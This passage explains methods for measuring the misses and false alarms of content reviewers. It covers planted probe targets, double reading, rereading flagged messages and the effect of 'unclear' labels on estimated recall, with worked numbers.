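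Planting known cases to make reviewers more alert has had mixed results. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, spreading known targets through the task, with feedback after each, reduced the number of overlooked targets. The benefit depended on how often the planted targets were of the same kind as the ones people missed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did no better than having two people screen each case. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and pairs of searchers, and that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped. The bursts also produced more false alarms, which would outweigh the benefit for a team counting misses. If reviewers labeled 1.1% of harmless messages as harmful instead of 1%, the 993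 extra wrong labels would nearly equal the number of real misses in the example corpus.

Having two people label every message doubles the work, but it shows how often they disagree and catches some of what each overlooks. A second reading of only the messages labelled harmful adds about 1% to the work and removes most of the mistaken harmful labels. A team with 2,000 readings available for unflagged messages might use most of them on new messages, a few to reread every message labelled harmful, and perhaps 200 on a random sample of messages that the first reviewer labelled harmless.

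Reviewers who can label a case "unclear" don't have to guess. In the crash study, readers marked 15 of the 407 reports as uncertain. Rafe and Das left these out of the main calculation, then checked the result if all 15 counted against the model. Specificity could fall from 100% to 97.1%. This made little difference among the reports found by the keyword search, because most of them did mention a pregnancy.

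Among unflagged messages, a few unclear labels can matter much more. If a sample of 1,000 contains one definite miss and five unclear messages, the estimate is 994 misses if all five are harmless and 5,964 if all five are harmful. Estimated recall is 80% in the first case and 40% in the second, before allowing for sampling error. The team can report both figures or ask whoever wrote the policy to decide whether the five messages are harmful.
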